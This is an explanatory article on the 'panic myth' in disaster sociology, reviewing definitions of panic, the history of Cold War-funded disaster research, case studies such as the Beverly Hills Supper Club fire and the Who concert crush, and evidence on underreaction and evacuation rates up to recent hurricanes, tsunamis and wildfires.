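# The panic myth and why authorities hold back frightening warnings

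## What does "mass panic" mean, and why was it expected?

The panic myth is the belief that people usually respond to disaster, or news of danger, with mass panic. Sociologists call it a myth because their fieldwork since the 1950s has found very little panic. The belief matters most to people who must decide whether to issue a warning. Suppose an engineer tells a county emergency manager that the dam above a town may fail by morning. The dam will probably hold, and if the manager expects drivers to ram each other on the only bridge and crowds to trample children at the bus station, she may conclude that sounding the sirens would kill more people than staying silent.

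Mass panic, as the term is used here, occurs when fear drives many people at once to flee or otherwise act in ways that ignore social rules and make the danger worse. Many writers have used the word more loosely, which has caused much of the argument over whether people panic.

### Fear, flight and panic

The American sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who had studied disasters since the early 1950s, sorted most definitions of panic into two groups in *The Sociology of Panic* (2001). The older, everyday usage equates panic with extreme and groundless fear. The word goes back to the Greek god Pan, who could supposedly terrify people when there was no threat. The other usage treats panic as a kind of flight in which people drop even the strongest social norms, as when parents abandon their young children to save themselves. The sociologist Neil Smelser combined the two in 1963, defining panic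 as "collective flight based on a hysterical belief". His definition covers investors who dump their shares as well as crowds that run.

In ordinary speech, "panic" also covers both fear and behaviour. The sociologist Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, quoted the Oxford English Dictionary, which links excessive alarm to "extravagant or injudicious efforts to secure safety", and noted that popular accounts often add selfishness. He objected to this link because people can be terrified and still file towards an exit. When survivors say that there was panic, they are usually describing how afraid they felt.

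Flight is also different from panic. In *Images of Disaster Behavior*, Quarantelli and Dynes (1971) use both words to mean withdrawal from a danger, but in panic the individual flees with no consideration for others. A family that drives out of a flood plain together and stops for a neighbour on the way is fleeing without panicking. Mawson (2005) added that people in flight are partly moving towards familiar people and places, which may not be safe.

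Officials can have good reason to worry about behaviour that is not panic. Fifty thousand careful drivers can still block a road. Before the year 2000, when many people feared widespread computer failures, the chair of the US Federal Reserve worried that customers would rush to withdraw their savings. Even if each customer had acted sensibly, the rush would have put the banks in trouble. Traffic plans and cash reserves are better responses to such problems than withholding warnings.

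Scholars have also disagreed about whether panic is irrational. Textbooks commonly say it is, meaning either that people act in ways that don't serve their goals or simply that things turn out badly. Quarantelli reported that researchers who had studied fires and disasters sharply criticised this view. Someone who runs through smoke to a door that turns out to be locked looks foolish to an investigator with a floor plan, but that person believed the door was the way out. These researchers saw no use in calling such behaviour irrational.

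The other long dispute is over whether panic is contagious. Many early accounts assumed that other people's fear overwhelms people and drives them to stampede. Others hold that panic, however defined, arises from meaningful interaction among the people involved, and they point out that very few onlookers join in even during extreme episodes. If fear spreads by itself, one frightened street could cause panic across a town, and an emergency manager could do little to prevent it by choosing her words carefully. But the content of her warning can guide people if they look to one another and weigh what they hear.

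Fewer cases will meet a strict definition of panic, which requires flight, broken norms and added danger all at once, than one that requires only terror. The strict definition is still the fair test of official fears, because the frightening forecasts describe trampling and abandonment. Some researchers would rather drop the word. Quarantelli himself told Clarke that he no longer thought panic should count as a social science concept, and that it was a label from popular talk.

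### Forecasts of collapse

People expected panic long before anyone studied it systematically. Gustave Le Bon's *The Crowd* (1895) popularised the idea that people in a crowd lose their own judgement and catch one another's emotions. In 1924, Robert Park and Ernest Burgess called panic "the crowd in dissolution" in their landmark early textbook of American sociology. According to Quarantelli, Richard LaPierre was the first sociologist to write about panic at length, in 1938. LaPierre contrasted panic with rehearsed responses such as school fire drills and illustrated it with anecdotes from journalism and popular books, a typical standard of evidence at the time.

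Meanwhile, British planners were estimating the effects of bombing London. In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the government on war planning, estimated that a sixty-day bombardment would kill 600,000 people and wound 1.2 million. It expected the psychological damage to be even greater. According to an article in The Psychologist, the committee feared "a disorderly general flight" from the capital, and the authorities planned to bring in some 17,000 regular troops and 20,000 reserve constables to control the exodus and prevent panic at the main railway stations. The historian Harold James cites a forecast of four million psychological casualties within six months. Wilfred Trotter, a surgeon who wrote about the herd instinct, had been a little more hopeful because he thought useful work for civilians and less class segregation would hold people together.

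The raids killed and injured far fewer people than the planners had expected, and the mobs never formed. In *The War and the People*, a review of the official history of the home front, the social scientist Wootton (1950) recalled that forecasters had predicted three cases of panic or hysteria for every physical casualty. Instead, officials had to coax people into leaving the cities.

Later historians have mostly upheld this picture, with qualifications. In *Public Panic and Morale*, Jones, Woolven and colleagues (2006) reviewed restricted government investigations and intelligence reports on major British towns and concluded that panic was rare and arose in defined circumstances. They attributed this partly to the public's active role in its own defence, much as Trotter had hoped, and partly to the weakness of the attack. German bombers could not deliver a concentrated blow over a wide area,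 so most civilians were likely to survive. Revisionist historians have argued that psychiatric casualties went unreported or that doctors treated them as physical illness. *Civilian Morale During the Second World War* reassesses that argument and offers little evidence that admissions for formal mental illness rose appreciably. In any case, hidden distress would count as panic only under the definition that requires nothing more than fear.

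### What the Bombing Survey found

The largest body of evidence came from Germany. In November 1944 the US government set up the Strategic Bombing Survey to establish what Allied air attacks had achieved. Its morale division interviewed 3,711 German civilians in 34 towns and cities in June and July 1945, and read captured letters and the regime's reports on public mood. The Survey published the results in *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947).

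Fear was very common. Of the people who described their reactions to the raids, 38% reported severe upset, intense fear or nervous collapse, and another 31% reported a milder or temporary fright. Only 22% reported little or no fear. Most never got used to the bombing. Yet the United States Strategic Bombing Survey listed the main psychological effects as "defeatism, fear, hopelessness, fatalism, and apathy", and did not include stampedes. Of the 33 cities where local officials supplied information on disorder, six had riots or demonstrations. The Survey had noted in a short summary in September 1945 that "by and large workers continued to work."

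Looting, theft and juvenile crime increased, although the Survey could not fully separate the effect of bombs from that of city size, because the biggest cities took the heaviest raids. Bombing did not strengthen morale, which the Survey measured by things like confidence in victory and willingness to go on with the war. Morale fell most steeply between towns without raids and towns with light ones, then levelled off, with a slight recovery on some measures under the heaviest bombing. The Survey's explanation was that the most demoralised people had left the heaviest-bombed cities and that apathy made the rest easier to control. *Learning from the Storm* (2014), an Atomic Skies blog post on the history of disaster research, says the Survey found that morale tended to rise under heavy bombing, but the published volume gives that only thin support.

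The German evidence is limited because the regime arrested, imprisoned and executed people for dissent, so some of the outward order may have come more from fear of the regime than from calm. The British evidence helps address this problem, because Britain had no such police state and also saw little panic.

Clarke reads the Survey as finding little chaos anywhere except for some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. People also left Hiroshima in large numbers as it burned, but by the next day thousands were returning to look for relatives and friends. It was hardly excessive to leave a burning city, and those who went back for their families were doing nearly the opposite of abandoning them.

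### How civil defence paid for disaster research

Planners in Washington took little comfort from the last war because they expected the next one to begin with a surprise atomic attack. In *Death and Resurrection in the Early Cold War*, Ghamari-Tabrizi traces how their anxiety led to a research programme. The Army Chemical Corps, which handled gas warfare, believed a gas attack would demoralise more people through fright than it would kill or permanently injure. Its scientific director could find no useful studies on the subject, and nobody could test it on human beings.

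The idea for a way round the difficulty came from an accident in Donora, Pennsylvania, where a temperature inversion trapped factory fumes over the town in October 1948. Twenty people died and more than 7,000 fell ill. An Army physician became interested in residents who had the symptoms without direct exposure to the fumes. The Corps approached the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, about a field study. The group that met to discuss it decided that people's memories would no longer be reliable by the time anyone had trained the interviewers. NORC instead proposed a standing team, ready to travel to the next disaster.

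The sponsors were open about their interest in panic. NORC's plan for the work listed "the reduction and control of panic reactions" first among the requirements for disaster control. At an Army conference on the plan in January 1950, one participant, Frank Fremont-Smith, described the country as "relatively ripe for a panic reaction". Another participant, Herbert Goldhamer of the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, doubted that knowing how people behave in a disaster would enable anyone to control it. The sociologist Shirley Star, who led the research at NORC, conceded that no peacetime disaster would match a wartime one, but proposed studying a dozen or two peacetime disasters to find what they had in common.

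NORC did the work between 1950 and 1954. Its biggest study followed the March 1952 tornadoes in Arkansas, which killed 46 people in and around Judsonia. According to Atomic Skies, 26 researchers arrived thirteen days later with tape recorders, chose a cross-section of homes and interviewed 423 people for about an hour and a half each. They asked about warning signs, panic, prayer, weeping and nightmares. Most people had tried to cope with the situation, however frightened they were. Quarantelli, then a graduate student on the project, later said the team had learned that many central beliefs about disasters "were mostly mythological".

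Other funding followed for the same purpose. A contract with the University of Maryland called for "methods for the prevention of panic," and three years of funding produced a four-page publication. Colonel John Wood, the Army doctor who had pushed hardest for the field studies, used almost the same phrase in 1951 when he asked the National Academy of Sciences to take up the subject. In 1952 the Academy's research council set up a Committee on Disaster Studies, which, with its successor, supported fieldwork until 1962.

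The Disaster Research Center opened at Ohio State University in 1963 under Quarantelli, Russell Dynes and Eugene Haas. Buchanan (2014), in *A Half-Century of Service and Scholarship*, quotes Quarantelli as saying that after the Berlin and Cuban crises, political and military leaders expected an atomic attack to cause "widespread 'panic' and a breakdown of the social order". The National Science Foundation rejected the founders' proposal for a series of field studies. The Office of Civil Defense and the Air Force's research office somehow saw the proposal and paid for it, and a civil-defence official suggested setting up a whole centre instead.

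The sponsors expected panic, but the researchers they paid reported hardly any, so a wish to please the funders cannot explain the findings. The sponsors interfered very little, and Quarantelli came to think that many of them had commissioned the work mainly to show that they were doing something. However, their funding did influence which disasters researchers studied, as Quarantelli argued in *Disaster Studies* (1987). Disasters studied as substitutes for an atomic attack had to be sudden and physically destructive, and when Quarantelli and Dynes generalised about disasters, their standard case was an earthquake or tornado in an American city. Dangers that build over years or have no precedent are well outside that range.

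### From disaster myths to late warnings

A disaster myth is a widely held belief about behaviour in disasters that research contradicts. By 1971 Quarantelli and Dynes could compare several of these myths with two decades of fieldwork. The myths were that people panic or sit dazed and helpless, that local organisations fail because their staff are in shock or at home with their families, and that looting spreads, morale collapses and the community sinks into chaos unless a strong leader takes over, preferably from outside.

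Quarantelli and Dynes thought the belief in panic leads officials to delay warnings. An official who holds this belief sees the hazard as possible but the panic as certain, so it seems reasonable to wait until the harm from the hazard looks about as large as the harm from the panic. In practice, that means waiting until the last minute. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a prompt warning would save 500 lives if the dam failed, and that the chance of failure is one in ten. The warning would then save 50 lives on average. A manager who thinks panic would kill 60 people stays silent until failure becomes more likely. If a warning would actually kill closer to one person, she should already have sounded the sirens.

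Her arithmetic is right but her estimate of panic is wrong, and this is the main complaint against officials who hold back warnings. Quarantelli and Dynes inferred that a belief in panic would lead officials to hold back, but they did not demonstrate it with a record of actual decisions. The complaint rests on three claims: that panic is rare, that officials believe otherwise, and that this belief changes their warnings. Studies of behaviour in disasters can test the first claim, and surveys can test the second. The third is the hardest to establish, because an official may believe in panic and still warn promptly, or may hold back for other reasons and mention panic afterwards.

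## How often do people panic in disasters?

Nobody can give a rate, but researchers who have looked for mass panic have found very few cases. Quarantelli told Clarke that in nearly 700 field studies the Disaster Research Center had found only "a very few marginal instances" of behaviour that anyone could call panic. Nine years earlier, in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, Quarantelli (1993) had drawn on more than 535 of these studies and on other researchers' work in some three dozen countries. He concluded that panic is "extremely rare if not actually nonexistent" in community disasters, by which he meant sudden events, such as earthquakes, that disrupt life in a whole town.

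Quarantelli counted people as panicking if they fled wildly, ran about aimlessly or became hysterical, but not if they were only afraid. The few cases of panic flight he accepted as genuine involved small numbers of people who ran a short distance for a short time. He thought such flight was more likely in a burning nightclub or hotel than in a town hit by a disaster.

The Center's researchers generally travelled to a disaster after it had struck and interviewed people who had lived through it or managed the response. Much of their interest lay in organisations such as fire departments and hospitals. They could miss brief episodes of panic, because a team that arrives two days later can't observe the first few minutes, and a fire chief answering questions about radio links may never have heard of a scramble at one back door. The 700 studies also weren't all tests of panic. In many floods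 and storms nobody has to compete for a way out, so the absence of panic there is weak evidence about how a crowd behaves when people do. Quarantelli also based his statement on long familiarity with the work and did not give a count.

Officials fear that crowds will trample people at bus stations and that drivers will ram each other on bridges. Panic on that scale would leave bodies and wrecked cars, and the police and hospital staff the Center interviewed would have known about it. The Center's record is therefore strong evidence against panic across a whole town, but much weaker evidence about small incidents such as people jamming a doorway.

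### A nightclub fire and a concert crush

The best-known evidence about doorways comes from two disasters that many people had blamed on panic. The sociologist Norris Johnson examined both, along with a run on an Ohio savings bank, in *Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order* (1987).

On 28 May 1977 about 1,200 people were in the Cabaret Room of the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Southgate, Kentucky, waiting for the singer John Davidson. Two side exits led outdoors, and a front exit led back into the club, which was on fire. According to Brennan (2017), an 18-year-old busboy named Walter Bailey went around reluctant superiors and interrupted the warm-up act to warn the audience. The comedians repeated the directions and cracked jokes to keep people calm. A handful of people went to the front exit, met smoke and flames, and turned back. The others filed calmly towards the side exits.

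People were still queuing at the side exits when smoke and fire poured into the room. Some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables and chairs, and one of the comedians said afterwards that panic began once the flames reached the hallway. Clarke, retelling Johnson's findings, points out that people did not hit those in front with chairs or overpower anyone weaker. He concludes that panic probably caused none of the 165 deaths. That may go a little too far, because the deaths occurred near the doors where people were pushing, and nobody can know whether the pushing contributed to any of them. But the pushing began only after smoke and fire had reached a queue that was already moving too slowly, and Clarke thinks more people would have escaped if they had felt some urgency sooner.

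Johnson and Feinberg later studied the escape of 1,215 patrons from the room, in work reviewed by Aguirre (2025) in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*. They found pushing and yelling where locked doors had sent some people back against the flow. Even then, most patrons were orderly, and helping was more typical than aggression. Staff kept looking after their guests, and some people returned to the burning building to search for relatives. Young (2024), in *Where the Smoke Was Coming From*, later used the police interviews and evacuation maps to build a dataset for computer modelling. One of the maps traces a re-entry.

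In August 1978, a grand jury nevertheless blamed the victims' "panic". According to a newspaper chronology reproduced in US Deadly Events' *1977 — May 28, Beverly Hills Supper Club Fire, Southgate, Kentucky*, the jurors also wrote that patrons had "failed to react and remained seated" after the warning, in some instances until it was too late. It is hard to see how people who sat still for too long could have died mainly of panic. Brennan lists overcrowding, too few exits and highly flammable interiors among the causes that people now agree on.

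The other disaster was on 3 December 1979 outside the Riverfront Coliseum in Cincinnati, where The Who were due to play at 8 p.m. According to Time's *The Stampede to Tragedy*, fans began gathering at about 1 p.m. By early evening 8,000 people had massed near the west gate, most of them with general admission tickets. One person in the crowd could not lift his arm to scratch his head, according to an account in US Deadly Events' *1979 — Dec 3, WHO Concert Crushing/Trampling, Riverfront Coliseum, Cincinnati OH*.

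After the doors opened, about 25 people fell. Others formed a human cordon to protect them, but people further back did not know that anyone had fallen and kept moving forward. Eleven people died in this crowd crush (injury or death from pressure in a packed crowd). A crush can happen without fear or flight, and the people at the back were moving forward to see a band, not to escape.

Johnson found that most people at the fire and the concert cooperated, and that strong emotion did not lead them to act against their own interests. Quarantelli called these findings unambiguous. Johnson did allow for selfish behaviour. He proposed that when order breaks down, people can still reason but have come to believe that nobody need be civil and everyone may compete, which he called "unregulated competition". The distinction is useful to anyone who manages a building, because opening a second door removes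 the reason to compete but might do little for a crowd that had stopped thinking.

Sieben and Seyfried (2023) found a similar mixture in witness statements from the Love Parade, a German music festival where 21 people died in a crush in 2010. Some people tried to get where they were going by any means, at the expense of others, but witnesses mentioned helping more often than any other behaviour. They described intense fear but rejected the idea of mass panic.

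### Survivors of a plane crash and the London bombings

American Airlines Flight 1420 tried to land at Little Rock, Arkansas, in a severe thunderstorm on 1 June 1999. It slid past the end of the runway, broke open and caught fire, and 11 of the 145 people aboard died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air crashes, published more than 30 pages of survivor testimony, and Clarke looked through it for signs of panic.

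Most of the survivors who answered a question about panic said there had been none. One man said that "panic set in", but he then described finding the back exit blocked, pulling at a hole in the fuselage with several other men, and letting a flight attendant and six to eight other people out before him. Another passenger thought people had panicked somewhat, but he described people working together to push open an exit door, and he had helped lift a row of seats off a woman. He also recalled people standing in single file, without shoving, in smoke so thick that they could barely see or breathe.

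Because 134 people survived Flight 1420, information about those who died could have changed this picture only so much. Clarke's argument is weaker where he overrules two witnesses who used the word "panic". He can fairly do so if panic must include selfish or reckless acts, but an investigator who reclassifies every report of panic as fear will never find panic. It is safer to ignore the label and list what people did. The acts Clarke reports are mostly waiting, lifting and pulling.

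The largest set of interviews about cooperation among strangers concerns the attacks of 7 July 2005, when bombs exploded on three London Underground trains and a bus. The psychologists John Drury, Chris Cocking and Stephen Reicher later gathered accounts of what people on the bombed trains had seen, done and experienced. According to Aguirre, the study used information from 90 survivors and 56 witnesses.

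These survivors described a sense of unity from going through the bombings together, and they helped each other partly because of it. They took risks for strangers as well as for people they knew. They believed they were still in danger after the explosions, so they were not helping only out of relief at having survived. But people on a train stopped in a tunnel have few chances to run, so the study is a better test of whether frightened people turn on each other than of whether they stampede. It also depends on what the survivors chose to tell.

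### Why people cooperate

Clarke's explanation is that people keep following everyday rules in a disaster, so they help those next to them when the theatre is on fire, just as they do in ordinary life. Evidence about who helped whom fits this explanation well. Drury, Carter and colleagues (2019) note in *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* that people at the supper club gave more help to the elderly and infirm than to the able-bodied, and that men at the Cincinnati concert tried to help women more than women tried to help men. People also make up new rules on the spot. In newspaper accounts by survivors of the 2001 World Trade Center attack, evacuees moved down the stairs in single file, without talking or cutting in.

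Other researchers put more weight on personal ties. Mawson argued that these ties draw fleeing people towards those they know. The psychologist Jonathan Sime tested a similar idea by studying the 1973 fire at Summerland, a leisure centre on the Isle of Man, and found that attachments to other evacuees strongly influenced which exit people chose.

Such loyalty can be fatal. Aguirre and his colleagues studied the 2003 fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, which killed 100 of the 465 people in the building. Thick, toxic smoke filled the club in under a minute. Most of the women were near the stage while the men from their groups were at the bar, and they set off in opposite directions to find one another. Some exits close to them went unused. People who had come alone took some of the shortest routes out and had the lowest death rate, while groups of four or more lost the highest proportion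 of their members. The correlation between a group's size and its members' chances of dying was 0.86 at the Station and 0.79 at the supper club, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

Researchers have not agreed on why larger groups fare worse, but Aguirre thinks their members probably spend longer looking for each other and end up at the back of the jam. If so, these deaths are nearly the opposite of what the panic myth predicts, because more people might have lived if everyone had run for the nearest exit.

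Drury and his co-workers argue that people help strangers in emergencies because shared danger makes them see themselves as a group and care about each other. They cite interviews with 21 survivors of emergencies including the crush at Hillsborough football stadium and the sinking of the cruise ship Jupiter. Most of those who identified strongly with the people around them said they had given help, compared with a minority of the others. The sample is small, and giving help may have made people feel closer.

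A representative survey of 1,240 survivors of the 2010 earthquake and tsunami in Chile offers better support. People more exposed to the disaster had a stronger sense of common fate, and those with a stronger sense of it identified more with other survivors. Identification predicted emotional support for others and, less directly, practical help for the community. A sense of common fate had no direct link to helping, which fits the theory that it leads to helping by first creating a shared identity. But the researchers surveyed people only once, so they could not show which feeling or act came first.

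Drury and colleagues believe that shared identity can also largely explain the effects of norms and personal ties. The Station fire gives reason to doubt this, because everybody in the building faced the same smoke, and people still crossed the room to find a particular friend or partner. Drury and colleagues also acknowledge that help varies between emergencies, and that in some evacuations people have acted individually and failed to coordinate.

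### What survivors cannot report

Nearly all of this evidence comes from survivors' accounts. That is a small problem for Flight 1420 but a larger one for the fires, which killed about one in seven of the people in the Cabaret Room and more than one in five at the Station. The dead may include people whom others knocked down, and their accounts are missing. Physical evidence, which doesn't depend on memory, helps a little. Rhode Island's chief medical officer told Aguirre that the bodies from the Station fire showed no marks of blows or other violence, which one would expect if people had fought their way to the doors. That information comes from private correspondence and covers only one fire.

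Survivors may also flatter themselves. Survivors of the Station nightclub fire said that they had not panicked but that people around them had. Some may have been hiding what they did. Others probably saw frightened people and mistook their fear for panic, as a television viewer might on seeing crowds run from the collapsing World Trade Center towers.

Brief episodes are even easier to miss, since a burst of panic that lasted a minute may not come up in interviews days or years later. When a bomb exploded in the Tower of London on 17 July 1974, a researcher named D. D. Smith was in the same room. According to Aguirre, Smith reported that of the 80 people there, 20 panicked and another 20 acted in a confused manner, and that panic occurred in six of the 21 groups of relatives and friends. Groups also restrained their members by showing them when to stop rushing out. One person in four is far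 more than disaster researchers usually report. Smith may have used a looser definition, and a bomb in a closed room is especially likely to cause panic. But he saw the first moments himself, which hardly any disaster researcher has done.

Video can fill some of this gap. Aguirre and the anthropologist Jesus Manuel Medrano have begun to analyse hundreds of YouTube videos of the earthquake that struck Mexico City on 19 September 2017. Many people ran from buildings they had good reason to think would collapse. Aguirre reports that the footage analysed so far shows no violence or aggression, and that only three or four people among hundreds were screaming or crying uncontrollably. Volunteers pulled children out of a school bus that falling debris had damaged. The analysis is preliminary, and the people who posted the videos chose what to show, though they would have had little reason to leave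 out a stampede.

Clarke concedes that nobody has surveyed disasters as a whole, so no statistics can show how rare panic is. Calculating a rate would require a list of dangerous events, a random sample from it and a fixed rule for what counts as panic. The claim that panic is rare rests instead on cases that researchers chose for their own reasons. But their choices don't obviously favour that claim. Johnson studied a fire and a crush that other people had blamed on panic, and he should have found plenty of it there if panic were common.

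## What do people do instead of panicking?

Most people who receive a disaster warning carry on with what they were doing, at least for a while, and many never leave. Disaster researchers therefore worry more about underreaction (responding to a real danger too late, too little or not at all) than about wild flight. Quarantelli and Dynes thought underreaction was much the bigger problem, because disorderly flight almost never happened and officials often struggled to get people to move.

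Their main example was Hurricane Carla, which struck the Texas coast in 1961. More than half a million people left coastal areas of Texas and Louisiana, by far the largest evacuation in recent American history until then. The storm killed 46 people, and Hurricanes: Science and Society, an educational website, credits the evacuation for the low toll. Many people stayed despite an intensive warning campaign that gave 52% of the population more than four days' notice. About 35% remained in their own homes, and another 22% stayed elsewhere in their communities, mostly with friends and relatives.

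Quarantelli and Dynes added these two groups together and concluded that a majority never left their own areas. But the same figures mean that about 65% left their homes. A family that moves from a beach house to a cousin's place on higher ground in the same town has still taken a protective action, which is anything a person does to avoid harm.

Evacuation rates also varied widely from place to place. *Evacuation Behavior and Problems* (Quarantelli, 1980) reviews about 150 sources, including the survey used in Moore's *Before the wind*, a study of the response to Hurricane Carla. In Cameron Parish, Louisiana, which had been through Hurricane Audrey a few years earlier, 96.6% of people left their homes. In Galveston about 67% did, but only about 29% of the population moved inland. Local Red Cross officials had put the figure at about 85%, so asking residents is a more reliable way to learn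 who has left than relying on official estimates.

Far fewer people evacuated after other warnings. When two hurricanes hit a New England city in quick succession, only 4% of the inhabitants evacuated each time, although many of the others may have lived in places they had little reason to leave. In Hawaii, about 59% of people who heard the siren for the 1960 tsunami did not leave.

People who do leave are usually orderly. In one large evacuation before a hurricane, only 0.6% of evacuees saw or had a traffic accident or breakdown, and the breakdowns were mostly flat tyres and broken fan belts. About 250,000 people left Mississauga, near Toronto, within 24 hours during a chemical emergency in 1979, and nobody died in traffic. Quarantelli also cites a review of 64 incidents in which more than a million people evacuated. Ten people died while leaving, seven of them in one helicopter crash.

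People also tend to leave with their families. *Families in Disaster* (Drabek and Boggs, 1968) drew on interviews with 278 of the roughly 3,700 families who evacuated in the Denver flood of June 1965. Among families who were together when the warning came, 92% left together. About 64% of the families whose members were apart reunited before they fled. A household may therefore need longer to leave than one person would, because somebody has to fetch the children. The sample included only families who had left, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of Denver's residents responded to the warning.

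### From hearing a warning to leaving

Researchers often divide the time between a warning and a response into steps, each of which can add delay. People have to notice the warning, understand it, believe it, judge that they are in danger themselves, check with others and decide what to do.

A heavy sleeper may not notice a siren, and someone who hears it may not know whether to climb a hill or go down to the basement. Researchers who staged evacuations of an underground station found that an alarm bell by itself gives people very little information. Spoken warnings can also confuse people if they conflict. During a chlorine leak in Louisiana, inconsistent messages from different organisations left residents unsure whether the warnings were official.

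The Denver families first reacted to the flood warnings with marked disbelief, whoever gave them. People get through ordinary life by assuming that an odd noise or a passing police car has an ordinary explanation, and they keep doing so when a flood is coming, which is why Quarantelli did not regard their disbelief as a denial of reality. They accept the threat slowly and underestimate it. Even after accepting that the flood will be severe, they may still feel that it won't reach them. Many of the Denver families never saw themselves as in danger, even as they left their houses.

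The longest delay may come from checking the warning with other people. Dynes and Quarantelli (1973) reported in *The Family and Community Context of Individual Reactions to Disaster* that 52% of the Denver families first heard of the flood from radio or television, usually with other family members present. They talked to neighbours face to face and telephoned friends and relatives, but only 9% of households tried to check with officials. People tended to leave or stay according to what those around them were doing, so a whole street can lose time while each household waits to see what the others do.

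Some people go to see the danger for themselves. During a tsunami warning in San Juan, Puerto Rico, 2,500 people evacuated the low-lying areas while about 10,000 others arrived to see the waves. After a magnitude 7.0 earthquake led to a tsunami warning in northern California in December 2024, some people headed for higher ground and others drove to the beach for a better view, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about Northern California's rare tsunami warning* (2024). The National Weather Service cancelled the warning after roughly an hour, before any wave was due.

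Officials can't stop people from checking a warning, but they can make checking quicker. A study of ten Colorado communities at risk of flooding concluded that people need confirmation that is immediate, consistent, official and available through many channels. Quarantelli thought such confirmation probably mattered more to an evacuation than the first warning did. A mother who hears a dam warning on the radio and then calls the sheriff's office will leave sooner if the person who answers has the same information.

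The steps are a simplification, because people sometimes leave for reasons other than deciding that they are in danger. Drabek found three other ways that the Denver families came to leave. Some had gone out to see the water or confirm the warning, and the police then stopped them from going home. Some accepted an invitation from relatives outside the threatened area. In other families, one worried person wanted to leave and the rest went along to keep the peace.

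### When waiting is reasonable

Delaying can be reasonable, because most people have heard many more tests, faults and false alarms than alarms that meant a fire. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an office alarm rings twenty times in ten years and only one ring means a fire. A worker who stays at her desk until she smells smoke or sees colleagues leaving will have been right to stay nineteen times. A minute spent looking down the corridor adds almost no danger if the fire is small and two floors below, but it could kill her in a fire as fast as the one at the Station nightclub.

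So waiting to confirm a threat can be sensible or deadly, depending on how fast the danger moves, and the person hearing the alarm often can't tell which. Quarantelli called this reluctance to leave adaptive in most cases. He argued that if people bolted at every sign of danger, their flight would cause the chaos that officials fear. He did not back this with a count of false alarms, but his material includes an example. As Hurricane Florence approached Panama City, Florida, in 1953, 64% of the people studied stayed despite repeated warnings, and the alarm turned out to be false. That doesn't prove they had judged the odds well, since they could have been lucky. Repeated false alarms may also weaken the response to later warnings (the cry-wolf effect).

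People who believe a hurricane forecast may still stay home because they can't afford to leave or have pets to look after. *The price tag of safety is often times too costly* (2017), an article from the University of Texas at Austin, reported that almost half of Americans had not saved enough to cover an unplanned $1,000 expense such as a hurricane evacuation. Pets are hard to transport, and many shelters won't take them. According to Fortune's *3 big reasons people defy hurricane evacuation orders and stay behind* (2024), studies have found that pet owners are significantly less likely to evacuate than other people.

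An evacuation can also cause injuries. When Japan warned coastal residents of a tsunami from Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula in July 2025, one woman died after her car went over a cliff on the way to higher ground. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2025), which follows tsunami risk in northern California, also reported ten injuries among evacuees in Hokkaido and eleven cases of heat exhaustion. These cases are few compared with the more than two million people under evacuation warnings. They would be a poor reason to ignore a warning on a low-lying shore, but they do give people already on safe ground a reason to stay there.

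People who underreact, doing less than the danger calls for, are not necessarily reasoning badly. They may have heard too late, had no car or made a reasonable guess that turned out wrong. Others do misjudge the risk. A warning that gives the place, the likely time and the height of the water would help both people with sensible doubts and people who are too optimistic, since both need a reason to think this alarm is different.

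### Evacuation rates since 2024

Evacuation rates vary widely with the hazard and the order given. Before Hurricane Milton reached Florida in October 2024, 80% to 90% of people left some coastal areas under mandatory evacuation. Further inland, about 45% to 50% left. These estimates come from cellphone data that Satchit Balsari of the research platform CrisisReady described in the Harvard Gazette's *Amid Hurricane Milton's devastation, a sliver of good news* (2024). Balsari saw them as good news about evacuation mandates but noted that about half the population had not left. Florida's residents also had recent memories of Hurricane Ian, which struck in 2022.

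The order itself probably explains only part of the gap, because the coast was also more dangerous. Some older evidence suggests that orders have a separate effect. In Denver, 61% of the people studied left because they took the authorities' warnings as instructions. They took messages from relatives or the media only as descriptions of the flood, sometimes even when the content was nearly identical.

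Far fewer people left during the Kamchatka tsunami warning in Japan than the 1.9 million under evacuation orders. Kim (2025) gave that figure in *Tsunami Warning Across Japan... Kamchatka 8.7 Earthquake, 1.9 Million Evacuated 'High Alert'*, a news report from Tokyo that day. PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk website, treated it as the number who left, writing that Japan had "evacuated over 1.9 million people". Ohtomo and Kimura, in *Behavioral decision-making processes in tsunami evacuation following the Kamchatka Peninsula earthquake*, surveyed 1,155 adults who were within four kilometres of the coast in the warning areas. During the initial advisory, 23% evacuated. After the authorities raised it to a warning, 17% did, while 41% deliberately stayed where they were and another 41% did nothing.

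The drop from 23% to 17% looks odd, since a warning is more serious than an advisory. Some people who had already reached safety may have answered that they were staying put. Many of those who did nothing said they had thought it would probably be fine this time, which Ohtomo and Kimura read as a sign of optimistic bias. But a major reason in all three groups was that people thought it was safer to stay put, and some of them were surely right.

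For *Evacuation Behavior in the Absence of Ground Shaking*, Hasegawa and Takabatake (2026) asked 283 people in the Japanese city of Shingu whether they thought they had been inside or outside the expected flood zone. Only 18% of them evacuated overall, but the rate was 31% among those who believed they were inside the zone and 11% among those who believed they were outside it. People had felt no strong shaking, because the earthquake was about 2,800 kilometres away, and 81% of those who evacuated did so because of official information. More than half of the evacuees left over an hour after the earthquake, but the authorities didn't upgrade the advisory to a warning until 76 minutes after it.

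The wave at Shingu was only about half a metre high, so staying at home did little harm that day. The worst case on the local hazard map is 14 metres, and the same response to a large tsunami would be worrying. But residents' behaviour in July 2025 is a weak guide to what they would do after a nearby earthquake, because violent shaking would also warn them. The survey relied on online volunteers and reached too few older people.

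In *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data*, Jiang, Lovreglio and colleagues (2026) studied evacuation from the Palisades and Eaton fires, which started in the Los Angeles area on 7 January 2025. They divided the area into squares about 2.4 kilometres wide and, for each square, compared the number of Facebook users with location services switched on with the number before the fires. In the evacuation zones, the number of users fell by up to about 60% for the Palisades fire and 40% for the Eaton fire. The fall in individual squares ranged from zero to 95% and was larger closer to the flames.

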